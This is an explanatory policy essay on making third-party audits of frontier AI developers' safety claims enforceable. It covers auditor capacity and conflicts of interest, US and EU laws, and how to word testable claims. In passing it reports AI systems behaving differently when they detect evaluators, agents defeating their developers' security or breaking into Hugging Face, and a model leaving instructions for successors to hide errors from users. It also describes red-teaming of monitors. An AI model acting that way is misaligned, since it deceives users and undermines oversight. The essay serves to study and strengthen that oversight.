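# Making third-party audits of AI developers' safety claims enforceable when the checking bodies are small or tied to the industry

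## What is audited, who does the auditing, and what makes an audit enforceable

Frontier developers, the best known of which are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. They make public statements about how dangerous their models are, how well their safeguards work and how carefully the companies themselves behave. A safety claim is any such statement that could turn out to be false. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a claim is false, because the evidence is in the company's logs, its unreleased models and its staff's knowledge.

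An auditor examines evidence the public does not have, compares it with a stated criterion and reports a conclusion. Investors rely on the same arrangement when they trust a company's accounts without seeing its bank statements. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judged that frontier AI auditing in their full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025, though it could build on a growing field of outside testing. Demand for auditors then exceeded supply. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI's chief executive quickly endorsed the idea, and President Trump presented a voluntary accord that encouraged AI companies to take on an independent auditor or evaluator. CNBC (2026) reported that the companies turned to a handful of small organisations that two months earlier had occupied "a relatively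 sleepy corner" of the industry.

### Who checks, and what kind of check it is

A car owner can measure the tread on her own tyres, a customer can insist on a test drive before buying, and an outside garage can do the yearly roadworthiness inspection. The garage's inspection is a third-party check, which means only that the checker is neither the maker of the claim nor its customer. A garage that belongs to the owner's brother is still a third party, but it is not independent.

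A developer auditing itself can see everything, but Brundage and colleagues give two reasons to distrust the result. The company may not understand the risks its systems pose to the outside world. It is also racing to release the product its safety team is supposed to hold back, which puts the team under pressure to narrow its questions or sign off early. A customer, such as a bank testing a model before buying a licence, has good reason to be strict but sees only the product. A third party can be free of sales pressure and groupthink but often lacks the access it needs to make a useful assessment.

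The kind of check matters as much as who makes it. An evaluation measures something, such as a car's stopping distance, without requiring a pass or fail. An audit adds a criterion. If a taxi firm claims to service every car each 10,000 kilometres, the auditor goes through the workshop's invoices to see whether it does. Certification is a formal statement that a car met the standard. Accreditation is the transport authority's finding that the garage is competent and impartial enough to issue certificates.

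Brundage and colleagues use slightly different terms for AI. In their usage, verification checks whether a specific claim is true, evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a model or an organisation, and an audit is when a third party does both with deep access to non-public information. They also propose four levels of assurance, or confidence in an audit's conclusion, based on how much the auditor verified and how much it took on trust. The lowest level matches the best practice of 2025. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible.

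The non-profit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) reviewed an Anthropic risk report, and the paper counts that review among the first audits to reach the lowest level. Three of the paper's authors work at METR, so the grade is not fully independent.

### What developers claim

Some safety claims concern what a model can do, such as "This model cannot carry out a week of research on its own." An evaluator tests such a claim by giving the model hard tasks. METR's *Updates* page lists a series of these evaluations, including one of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September 2026. The results may depend on who appears to be running the test. In August 2026 the non-profit lab Transluce kept its tasks the same and changed only the identity it presented to the model. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that answers to people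 who appeared to work at AI labs tended to be more cautious. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator whom the model can recognize as one may still see more cautious behavior than the public does.

Other claims concern safeguards, the measures meant to prevent harm from a capable model. A developer might say that its monitoring system would catch a misbehaving AI agent (a model that acts on a computer by itself). In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, also found new vulnerabilities. Such exercises are useful and take little staff time. But whether a few vulnerabilities make the company's claim false depends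 on what the company had claimed, and without a criterion for judging that, the exercise is an evaluation rather than an audit.

Claims about the company's own conduct are the hardest for an outsider to check, such as claims that it followed its release policy, told its board about an incident, or is slowing down. Testing a model cannot settle them. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's view that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. An evaluator can judge that pace only from internal records and conversations with staff.

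Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessment in late 2025 dealt mostly with capabilities, increasingly with tendencies such as deception, and little with governance, safety culture or the controls around a model. METR's list for 2026 has much more on safeguards and on companies' own risk reports. But one organisation's list is weak evidence about the whole field, and most evaluators in the 2025 survey had only an ordinary user's access.

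### The bodies that might do the checking

Governments have built their own technical institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. The European Commission's AI Office buys technical help from METR on assessing the risk that humans lose control of AI systems.

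Outside government, the organisations that come up repeatedly are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. Most such organisations are non-profits, but commercial firms are entering the field too. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, is due to test safeguards at Anthropic, and the start-up Vals AI builds tests of how models perform on industry-specific tasks.

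All of these bodies are small compared with the developers. The table's figures for the AI Security Institute come from the institute and from AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, and the rest come from CNBC and METR.

| Body | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (government) | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million a year; a further £120 million announced in October 2026 |
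| METR (non-profit) | Fewer than 50 full-time staff | $13.6 million in contributions in 2024; about $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026 |
| Vals AI (commercial) | About 30, up from 8 within the year | $40 million funding round in August 2026 |
| Leading developers | Thousands each | Tens of billions of dollars raised |

AFP does not say over what period the extra £120 million would be spent. It would nearly triple the institute's budget if spent in a single year, but add less than half to the annual budget if spread over four. METR's $71 million consists of pledges that may cover several years, while the $13.6 million is what donors gave in one year. The increase is still real, since in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) METR was asking for about $5 million for each of three lines of work. METR is not typical, however, and its funding is not evidence of how much money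 Apollo, Transluce or SecureBio have.

METR's $71 million is about a third of one per cent of $20 billion, the least that "tens of billions" can mean. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, since most of what developers raise pays for computing and staff to build products, and an auditor does not have to train a frontier model to examine one. Expertise is a fairer measure. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs to mirror the development team role for role, because it cannot audit a role it lacks. An organisation of fewer than 50 people cannot do that for a company of thousands, let alone for several at once.

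Brundage and colleagues argue that private bodies should carry out the audits, while governments set minimum requirements for auditors and punish negligent ones. They oppose having governments do the audits themselves because, in their view, public agencies struggle to hire and keep specialists and to keep up with new models, and concentrating power over AI in one institution is unwise.

The UK institute does not fit the first half of that argument well, since it has at least twice as many technical staff as METR has full-time staff of any kind. But it is only one institute, and probably an exceptional one. It calls itself the largest and best-funded team of its kind in the world in a job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026). Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce also co-wrote the paper, and those organisations would presumably get some of the work.

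### Seven links

An audit regime is enforceable if a false claim is likely to come to light, to reach someone with the power to act, and to lead to a correction or a penalty. For that to happen, seven things have to be in place:

1. A duty. Someone with authority obliges the developer to undergo the audit, so that it cannot decline or stop halfway.
2. A testable claim, worded so that evidence could show it to be false.
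3. A competent and independent auditor.
4. Access to the models, records and people that the claim is about.
5. An honest report, delivered to somebody who can act on it.
6. A check on the auditor. One form is a backcheck, in which a different body repeats part of the audit unannounced.
7. A consequence for the developer if the claim was false.

An invented case shows what happens when one of them is missing. A developer, Northgate, has told the public that its chatbot has "robust protections" against requests for help with nerve agents. The law requires a yearly audit of these protections. The auditor knows the field, takes no money from Northgate and receives the chatbot exactly as customers use it, along with the logs. It makes 200 attempts to get forbidden instructions, and 31 succeed. The auditor reports this to the regulator, and a second team repeats 50 of the attempts and finds a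 similar rate. The regulator can impose a heavy fine.

Northgate's lawyers reply that "robust" never meant "perfect", and that a chatbot which refused 169 times out of 200 is robust. The regulator has no false statement to punish, and the chatbot stays on sale unchanged, only because Northgate never made a testable claim. If Northgate had written that fewer than one attempt in a hundred would succeed, the 31 successes would have proved the claim false.

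A chain of seven fairly reliable links can still fail often. If each link holds nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain holds 0.9⁷ of the time, or about 48 per cent. This figure is only an illustration, because real links are not independent. An auditor afraid of losing a client, for example, may ask for less access and also write a softer report. But the calculation suggests why an expensive repair to one link can change so little.

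In late 2026, outside auditors have better access and more freedom to report than before, but developers have no legal duty to grant either. Six METR employees now have access to Anthropic's internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk teams, and according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. But Anthropic invited METR in, and Trump described the White House accord as "morally binding". OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, complained that the terms fell short of what its chief executive had pledged in September. He also noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything. Without a legal duty, nobody could make it fulfil the rest of the pledge either.

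### Too small and too close

The bodies that might supply the auditor may lack resources, have ties to the industry, or both. An auditor short of people or time may miss a false claim. A conflict of interest is any stake in money, access, career or friendship that gives an auditor a reason to misreport its findings, and an auditor with one may notice the false claim but play it down. Outsiders can't tell these failures apart because both produce a clean report.

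An evaluator that lacks resources may miss problems, and it may also fail to protect the secrets that developers share with it. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, when they tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes that the attackers reached nothing sensitive, and it increased its security spending afterwards. But an evaluator that cannot afford good security gives developers a strong excuse to refuse it access.

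Auditors can have ties to the industry without being paid by it. METR accepts no money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers, but the companies give it free use of their models, which METR calls "significant free tokens". Its founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and the UK institute's chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team. None of this shows that anyone has biased a finding, and much of it is how these people learned the job.

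Fixing one weakness can therefore worsen the other. Evaluators can get more money most quickly from AI developers, and Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its work, though it says that funding should in the long run come from pooled or government sources. Seating an evaluator's staff among the developer's engineers is the quickest way to give it more knowledge, but Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, described that arrangement to Krywko as a recipe for "cultural capture".

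A government short of specialists can delegate checks to outside bodies or to the company's own staff while keeping legal responsibility. It can also rely on self-regulation, in which companies write and enforce the rules themselves or through a body they fund. Both options save public money. Self-regulation always makes the checks less independent of the company, and delegation does so when the company's own staff do the checking.

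Public funding does not guarantee independence from the industry either. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) records that the British budget that gave the AI Security Institute its extra £120 million also put £140 million into a unit that backs promising British AI companies, so the same government is paying for the inspector and investing in the industry. The budget also set aside £100 million for a laboratory to guard against biological threats, and TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI firms promised the laboratory £200 million in credits for their models. The laboratory is not an auditor, but a public body that gets twice as much in credits from AI firms as in cash from the state would find it awkward to come into conflict with them.

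Every rule that keeps industry at a distance, such as METR's refusal of company money, also closes off a source of funds or staff. Donors can make up some of the difference, as shown by METR's commitments and by a single grant of $22.7 million to the research non-profit Epoch AI in October 2026. Epoch AI's *Funders* page attributes the grant to Coefficient Giving.

Donations help less with hiring. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) described strong interest from candidates, but later that year Barnes said METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. A rule against hiring auditors from the developers would cut one obvious tie to the industry, but it would also have excluded Barnes, who came from one.

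## What current and proposed laws require

In late 2026, no American or EU law in force required frontier developers to undergo an outside audit. Illinois had passed a law requiring one, but the requirement does not take effect until 1 January 2028. Laws in California, New York and the EU require developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents or test their own models, but largely let them decide whether an outsider checks the results.

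### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

The audit duty applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A company that meets only the computing threshold must publish some facts about each new model and report serious incidents, but it need not hire an auditor. A start-up with a very powerful model and billions in investment would therefore be exempt from the audit if its revenue, combined with that of any affiliates, did not exceed $500 million.

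The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with one section of the Act. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a framework, which is a written plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to publish a report with each new model. The developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident involving a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime committed without human oversight, or a model that escapes control. The audit therefore covers some safety claims, but not a claim that a chatbot is suitable for teenagers.

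The Illinois Act requires an audit of the developer's compliance, so DLA Piper (2026) overstated the duty when it described Illinois as the first state to require third-party audits of AI models. If a developer's framework promises two rounds of tests for whether a model can help with biological weapons, and a senior manager's approval before each release, the auditor must check whether the company ran both rounds and whether the manager approved. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls. The Act does not require the auditor to repeat the tests or to try the model at all.

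The Act requires a developer to describe its approach to using outside testers and to state how far they took part in assessing each new model. But a developer that used none could apparently meet the second requirement by saying so.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether METR's free use of developers' models would count as one. The Act also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which may be hard to identify in such a new field.

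The finished report goes to the developer first. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's Attorney General and Emergency Management Agency. The developer does the redacting itself and may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the cuts as far as those concerns allow. Even if the officials ask for the report, the Act gives them only a redacted version.

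An auditor could therefore write an honest and damaging report, and the state would see only part of it. The Attorney General might get the rest by other legal means, and the Act seems to allow for this, since it exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from freedom-of-information requests. But officials may not realize that a redacted passage is worth a legal fight, because they don't know what it says.

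The Illinois Act requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. It sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. The duty to have a framework begins on the same day as the duty to have it audited, so an auditor hired in January 2028 would have little compliance with the Act to examine, and the first reports may not appear until late that year or in 2029.

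From 2027, Illinois will require each large developer to file a yearly disclosure statement and pay a share of the agency's cost of administering the Act.

### California and New York

California nearly required audits two years before Illinois did. According to the California Legislature's summary, SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2026. The Attorney General could also have asked for the unredacted report, a power that Illinois officials lack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

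California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, has applied since 1 January 2026 and does not require audits. According to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, it focuses largely on public reporting. Developers must publish information about what their systems can do and the risks they pose, and large developers must also publish a safety framework each year. Developers must report a critical incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

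*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends this design. Because the companies have most of the technical knowledge, the law leaves them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and it gives government bodies the means to verify what they claim. But with no compulsory auditor, the state has to verify a developer's claims largely from documents the developer wrote, together with incident reports and whatever employees disclose. The paper itself concludes that California will need a stronger supply of evaluators.

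The final, amended text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also has no audit duty. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) found "no analog in California or New York law" to the Illinois audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reached the same view, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the audit among Illinois's additions to the model it took from the other two states. The three laws otherwise use very similar definitions and thresholds. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

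In September 2026 California also passed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set standards for auditors and create a public register of them, but neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote of an earlier version of AB 1405 that it "neither mandates audits nor prescribes how audits are to be carried out". Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* groups the California laws with the Illinois Act and a Virginia study of licensing, but of the three states only Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor.

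### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) covers more models than the American laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, and the Act sets no minimum revenue for developers. Since 2 August 2025, developers of such models have had to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer's own staff may do all of the evaluation. The European Commission may, but need not, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

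A developer can show that it complies with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter goes further than the Act. Companies that sign it commit to having qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, as well as testing it themselves, and to giving the Commission's AI Office any reports the evaluators produce.

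The commitment has two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. A developer can also skip the evaluation if it looked early for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

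The second exception seems reasonable, since a developer cannot hire evaluators when none are available, but it weakens the commitment most when evaluators are scarce, as they were in 2026. If the few qualified organisations are busy, a developer can release a model that no outsider has tested and still meet its commitment. A developer that wants to avoid testing also has no reason to help increase the number of evaluators.

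Signing is also optional. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it never made the commitment about outside evaluators, though it still has to comply with the Act.

| Instrument | Who is covered | What an outsider must check | Who may check | Who receives the result | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue above $500 million | Compliance with the framework, reporting and truthfulness duties | A competent third party with no financial interest; the developer chooses | The developer in full; the public, the Attorney General and the Emergency Management Agency in redacted form | 1 January 2028 |
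| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with thresholds close to those of Illinois | Nothing | No auditor required | No audit report; frameworks go to the public and incident reports to the state | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, with thresholds close to those of Illinois | Nothing | No auditor required | No audit report | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Nothing, unless the Commission decides to evaluate a model | The developer's own staff; the Commission or experts it appoints | The Commission, for evaluations it orders | 2 August 2025 |
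| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Developers that sign | The model's systemic risks, with two exceptions | Qualified independent evaluators | The AI Office | Published July 2025; voluntary |

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois Act as a move from transparency to verification. The Act requires outside review, but the reviewer examines mostly documents and does not have to test the model itself. The EU code provides for outside testing of the model, but developers can decline to sign the code.

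### The FRONTIER Act

All federal measures were still voluntary in late 2026, including the White House accord. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance.

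The main proposal for a federal audit duty is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it on 23 July 2026, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the original co-sponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require developers to have risk-management frameworks, report incidents and undergo independent audits, with heavier duties for larger developers.

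*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traces the bill to a broader one, the Great American AI Act. *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that the parent bill would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Most of the opposition has been to the freeze. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that in December Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, was still objecting to a three-year bar on state laws in the FRONTIER Act, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

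If Congress passed such a bar during 2027 and it covered Illinois's audit duty, it could suspend the only compulsory audits in the country before the first one began. The Illinois Act lets a developer follow a federal law instead if that law requires audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's, but Congress could override that condition.

OpenAI supports only parts of the bill, including the audit proposal, which Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, endorsed at a meeting with lawmakers in September 2026. This was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The endorsement matters because OpenAI will find it awkward to fight compulsory audits after publicly accepting them. But the company would also gain from a single national rule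 if it replaced stricter state ones.

The bill had not passed by December, and its sponsors may soon split over it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, so Illinois's audit requirement would survive if it proved stricter. It would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, when unpassed bills lapse and must be reintroduced. President Trump could veto any bill that Congress passes.

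A rival bill, the American AI Security Act, would have the government do the checking. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November. The National Security Agency would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, to review a model before release. Gottheimer argues that outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to take the government's place. But if the government misses its deadline, the developer may release the model, so a staff shortage would remove the check without delaying the release, as under the EU code.

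### California's recommendations

After the summer's incidents, Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order cited both apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products and cases of AI agents working to defeat their developers' security. It revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted. The order led to *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report dated 16 November that California's Government Operations Agency wrote with advice from four outside experts.

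The report, which is not law, recommends that the state rather than the companies set minimum safety standards, and that every large developer undergo independent testing throughout the training, development and release of its models, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would license the auditors and could revoke the licence of any that was no longer competent or independent enough. CalMatters reports that the state would also consider assigning auditors to developers, so that developers no longer hire their own. Auditors would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing the Anadolu news agency.

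This would close several of the gaps in the Illinois Act. Developers would no longer write the standard they have to meet or redact the state's copy of the report, and they would no longer pick their auditors if the state decided to assign them. The plan would also place the burden of proof on the developer. Wiblin, a podcast host who is campaigning for the plan, explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that if a developer could not show that it complied, a court could forbid further development of its models until it did. He concedes that there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every developer in depth.

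As of early December, none of this had reached the legislature, which could not take up new bills until its scheduled return on 7 December. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January and has welcomed the report's proposals on standards and independent verification.

Timing may matter as much as political will. Wiblin notes that a law California passes in 2027 would by default take effect in January 2028, the same month as the Illinois audit duty. An urgency measure would take effect when signed, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. Democrats hold that many seats, but they might have to weaken the bill to keep nearly all of their members' votes. A bill passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends.

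### Whether audits should be compulsory

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California Assemblymember behind AB 1405, worries that companies will have their models tested to reassure the public rather than to find problems. Strong legal requirements can prevent that, she told Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argues that when an organisation commissions an assessment because the law requires it, it tends to do the least that will satisfy the law, and the assessors find it harder to win support for deeper changes.

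Bauer-Kahan and O'Shaughnessy can both be right, because they have different companies in mind. Bauer-Kahan's argument is strongest for a developer that would otherwise refuse an audit or arrange a superficial one, while O'Shaughnessy's is strongest for one that already lets outsiders in and might start to treat their reviews as a formality. Anthropic, for example, already gives METR more access than the Illinois Act would require.

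A legal duty to commission audits could mean that more developers are audited, but less thoroughly. As an invented example, suppose five developers each make ten false safety claims. Without a duty, two of them invite thorough auditors, who find eight false claims at each, and the other three invite nobody, so 16 of the 50 are found. With a duty, all five commission the legal minimum. If a minimal audit finds four of a developer's ten false claims, the total rises to 20. If it finds three, the total falls to 15, slightly worse than without the duty.

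Two assumptions in that calculation favour O'Shaughnessy. The first is that reluctant developers make no more false claims than willing ones, although a company with something to hide has more reason to refuse an audit. The second is that thorough voluntary audits end once a minimal one becomes compulsory, although nothing in the Illinois Act would stop Anthropic from keeping METR's staff in the building while a different firm did the statutory audit. The argument therefore depends largely on whether a legal minimum displaces the better work that some companies already allow.

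Illinois will offer a partial test of the two views. If O'Shaughnessy is right, the developers that were most open in 2026 and 2027 should give their auditors less access after January 2028, or end the voluntary arrangements and point to the statutory report. If Bauer-Kahan is right, developers that had avoided outside scrutiny should start to correct claims and change their practices after an audit. Counting audits or clean reports would not show who is right, since an audit done for show produces both. A backcheck at each company would be a better measure, because it could show how many false claims the statutory auditor had missed.

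Even then, the evidence would be thin. Only a handful of companies exceed both Illinois thresholds, they have known about the requirements since July 2026, and California may change its rules in the same month. Older audit duties could supply more cases. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act already makes the largest online platforms pay for a yearly independent audit, and researchers could compare what those auditors found with what regulators later discovered.

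Bauer-Kahan has heard from evaluators that they have to be careful because they want the companies to let them back in. A legal duty to undergo audits would not remove this pressure by itself. A law can require an audit every year, but under the Illinois Act the developer still chooses the auditor.

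## Stating a safety claim so that an audit can test it

A law can require annual audits, but the auditor still needs a claim that evidence could prove wrong. Northgate, the invented developer, went unpunished because its claim that its chatbot was "robust" could not be tested in this way. "Rigorous" and "well protected" are no easier to test.

### The parts of a testable claim

A testable claim names the system or practice it covers. "Our chatbot" is too vague, because a developer rarely has just one. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies also keep preview versions for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A company could show an auditor its safest system and let readers assume that the finding applied to the rest. Versions from before the release also matter. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*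 (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents such as OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026, because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

The claim also needs a criterion that describes the test as well as the number. "Fewer than one attempt in a hundred will succeed" is incomplete, because a novice and a trained chemist with a week to spare would get very different results. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors write down their questions, measures and pass marks before they see any results, as scientists do when they preregister a trial. They also want auditors to choose the measures themselves. Otherwise, the company making the claim could choose a test it will pass.

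Next, the company has to say what evidence would show the claim to be false, and keep that evidence. Suppose a company says its monitoring software reads everything its AI agents do, but the company deletes the records after a day. The claim may well be true, but an auditor who arrives a month later can't check it.

Finally, the claim needs to state how long people may rely on it and which changes would void it sooner. Giving a chatbot a new filter is one such change, because an auditor has to treat the result as a different system.

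Outside testing can also start without a claim. OpenAI describes some of its work with outside laboratories as open-ended testing, in which the laboratories use their own methods and reach their own claim about a model. Such testing can find dangers that the company did not think to make claims about, so it is worth keeping alongside audits of stated claims.

### A worked example: "our model weights are well protected"

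This example is invented. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may protect its public service well but leave its stored weights comparatively exposed.

Northgate has been telling customers that "our model weights are well protected". After some argument with its auditor, it replaces the sentence with this one:

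> From 4 January to 4 July 2027, only 12 named employees could read or copy the weights of our model Northgate 3, in the two data centres that hold them. The storage system logged every access, and every access had prior written approval. A security engineer outside the group of 12 reviewed the log each week. Customers may rely on this statement until 31 December 2027, unless we first move the weights, give anyone else a copy or replace the logging software.

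The auditor and the company then agree on what to look at and what would count as failure.

| What Northgate claims | Records the auditor samples | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Only 12 employees could reach the weights | The permission settings at both data centres on ten dates that the auditor picks | Any other person or program with permission to read or copy, even if it never did |
| The system logged every access | The release team's separate notes of 20 occasions when it loaded the model onto new servers | Any loading that is missing from the access log |
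| Every access had prior written approval | 60 entries drawn at random from the log's 2,400, with their approvals | Any entry with no approval, or with one dated afterwards |
| An outsider to the group reviewed the log weekly | All 26 review notes | A missing week, or a reviewer from the group of 12 |

The release team's notes are included because an auditor cannot find missing entries by reading the log alone. The auditor has to start from another record of the same events and check that each event appears in the log.

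In this invented audit, all 20 loadings appear in the log and all 26 reviews took place. Two of the 60 sampled entries have no written approval. One is for an engineer whose manager had agreed by phone. The other is for a backup program that copied the weights once a week, using an account not on the list of 12. Two of Northgate's four statements are therefore false, although nobody stole anything.

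An auditor's choice of records can matter more than how many it reads. The auditor was a little lucky to find the backup program in the log, because the program made only 26 of the 2,400 entries and a random sample of 60 had slightly less than an even chance of including any of them. A sample with no unapproved entries would have been weak evidence that every access had approval. The permission settings, by contrast, showed the extra account on all ten dates.

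The claim about weekly reviews passed the audit, even though reviewers had missed the program 26 times in a row. Northgate had promised that somebody would review the log but had not said what a review involved. A better claim would require the reviewer to match each entry with an approval. It would still cover less than "well protected" seems to, because one of the 12 approved employees could be working for a thief.

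### Apollo's four claims at OpenAI

Apollo Research will soon run this kind of check on a set of OpenAI's claims. Under the plan in Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the training and controls meant to keep them, or their successors, doing what the company intends. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's list of the claims Apollo will assess: that training did not incentivise subversion, that strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

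The claim about internal use is the easiest to disprove, since one confirmed attempt would be enough. Proving it true is much harder, because Apollo would have to know that the records were complete and that it had recognised every attempt in them. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says that Apollo's access will cover only agreed models and periods. A finding of no attempts will therefore mean little unless it names the models and periods it covers.

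Training records could refute the claim about incentives. Developers train models partly by scoring their behaviour and reinforcing whatever scores well, so Apollo could look for cases in which a model subverted its controls and got a high score. It is less clear how many such cases would amount to an incentive, or which behaviour counts as subversion. According to UA.News, OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. That is bad, but hiding a mistake from a user does not necessarily subvert the developer's controls. If Apollo and OpenAI agree on how to classify such borderline cases before they look at the records, neither can change the criteria afterwards.

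The claim about evaluations depends on the word "strong". If Apollo provokes subversion, the claim is false. If it doesn't, the model may be well behaved, the tests may have been weak, or the model may have realised it was being tested. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), which describes earlier joint work with Apollo, acknowledges that results can be confounded when models know they are being tested.

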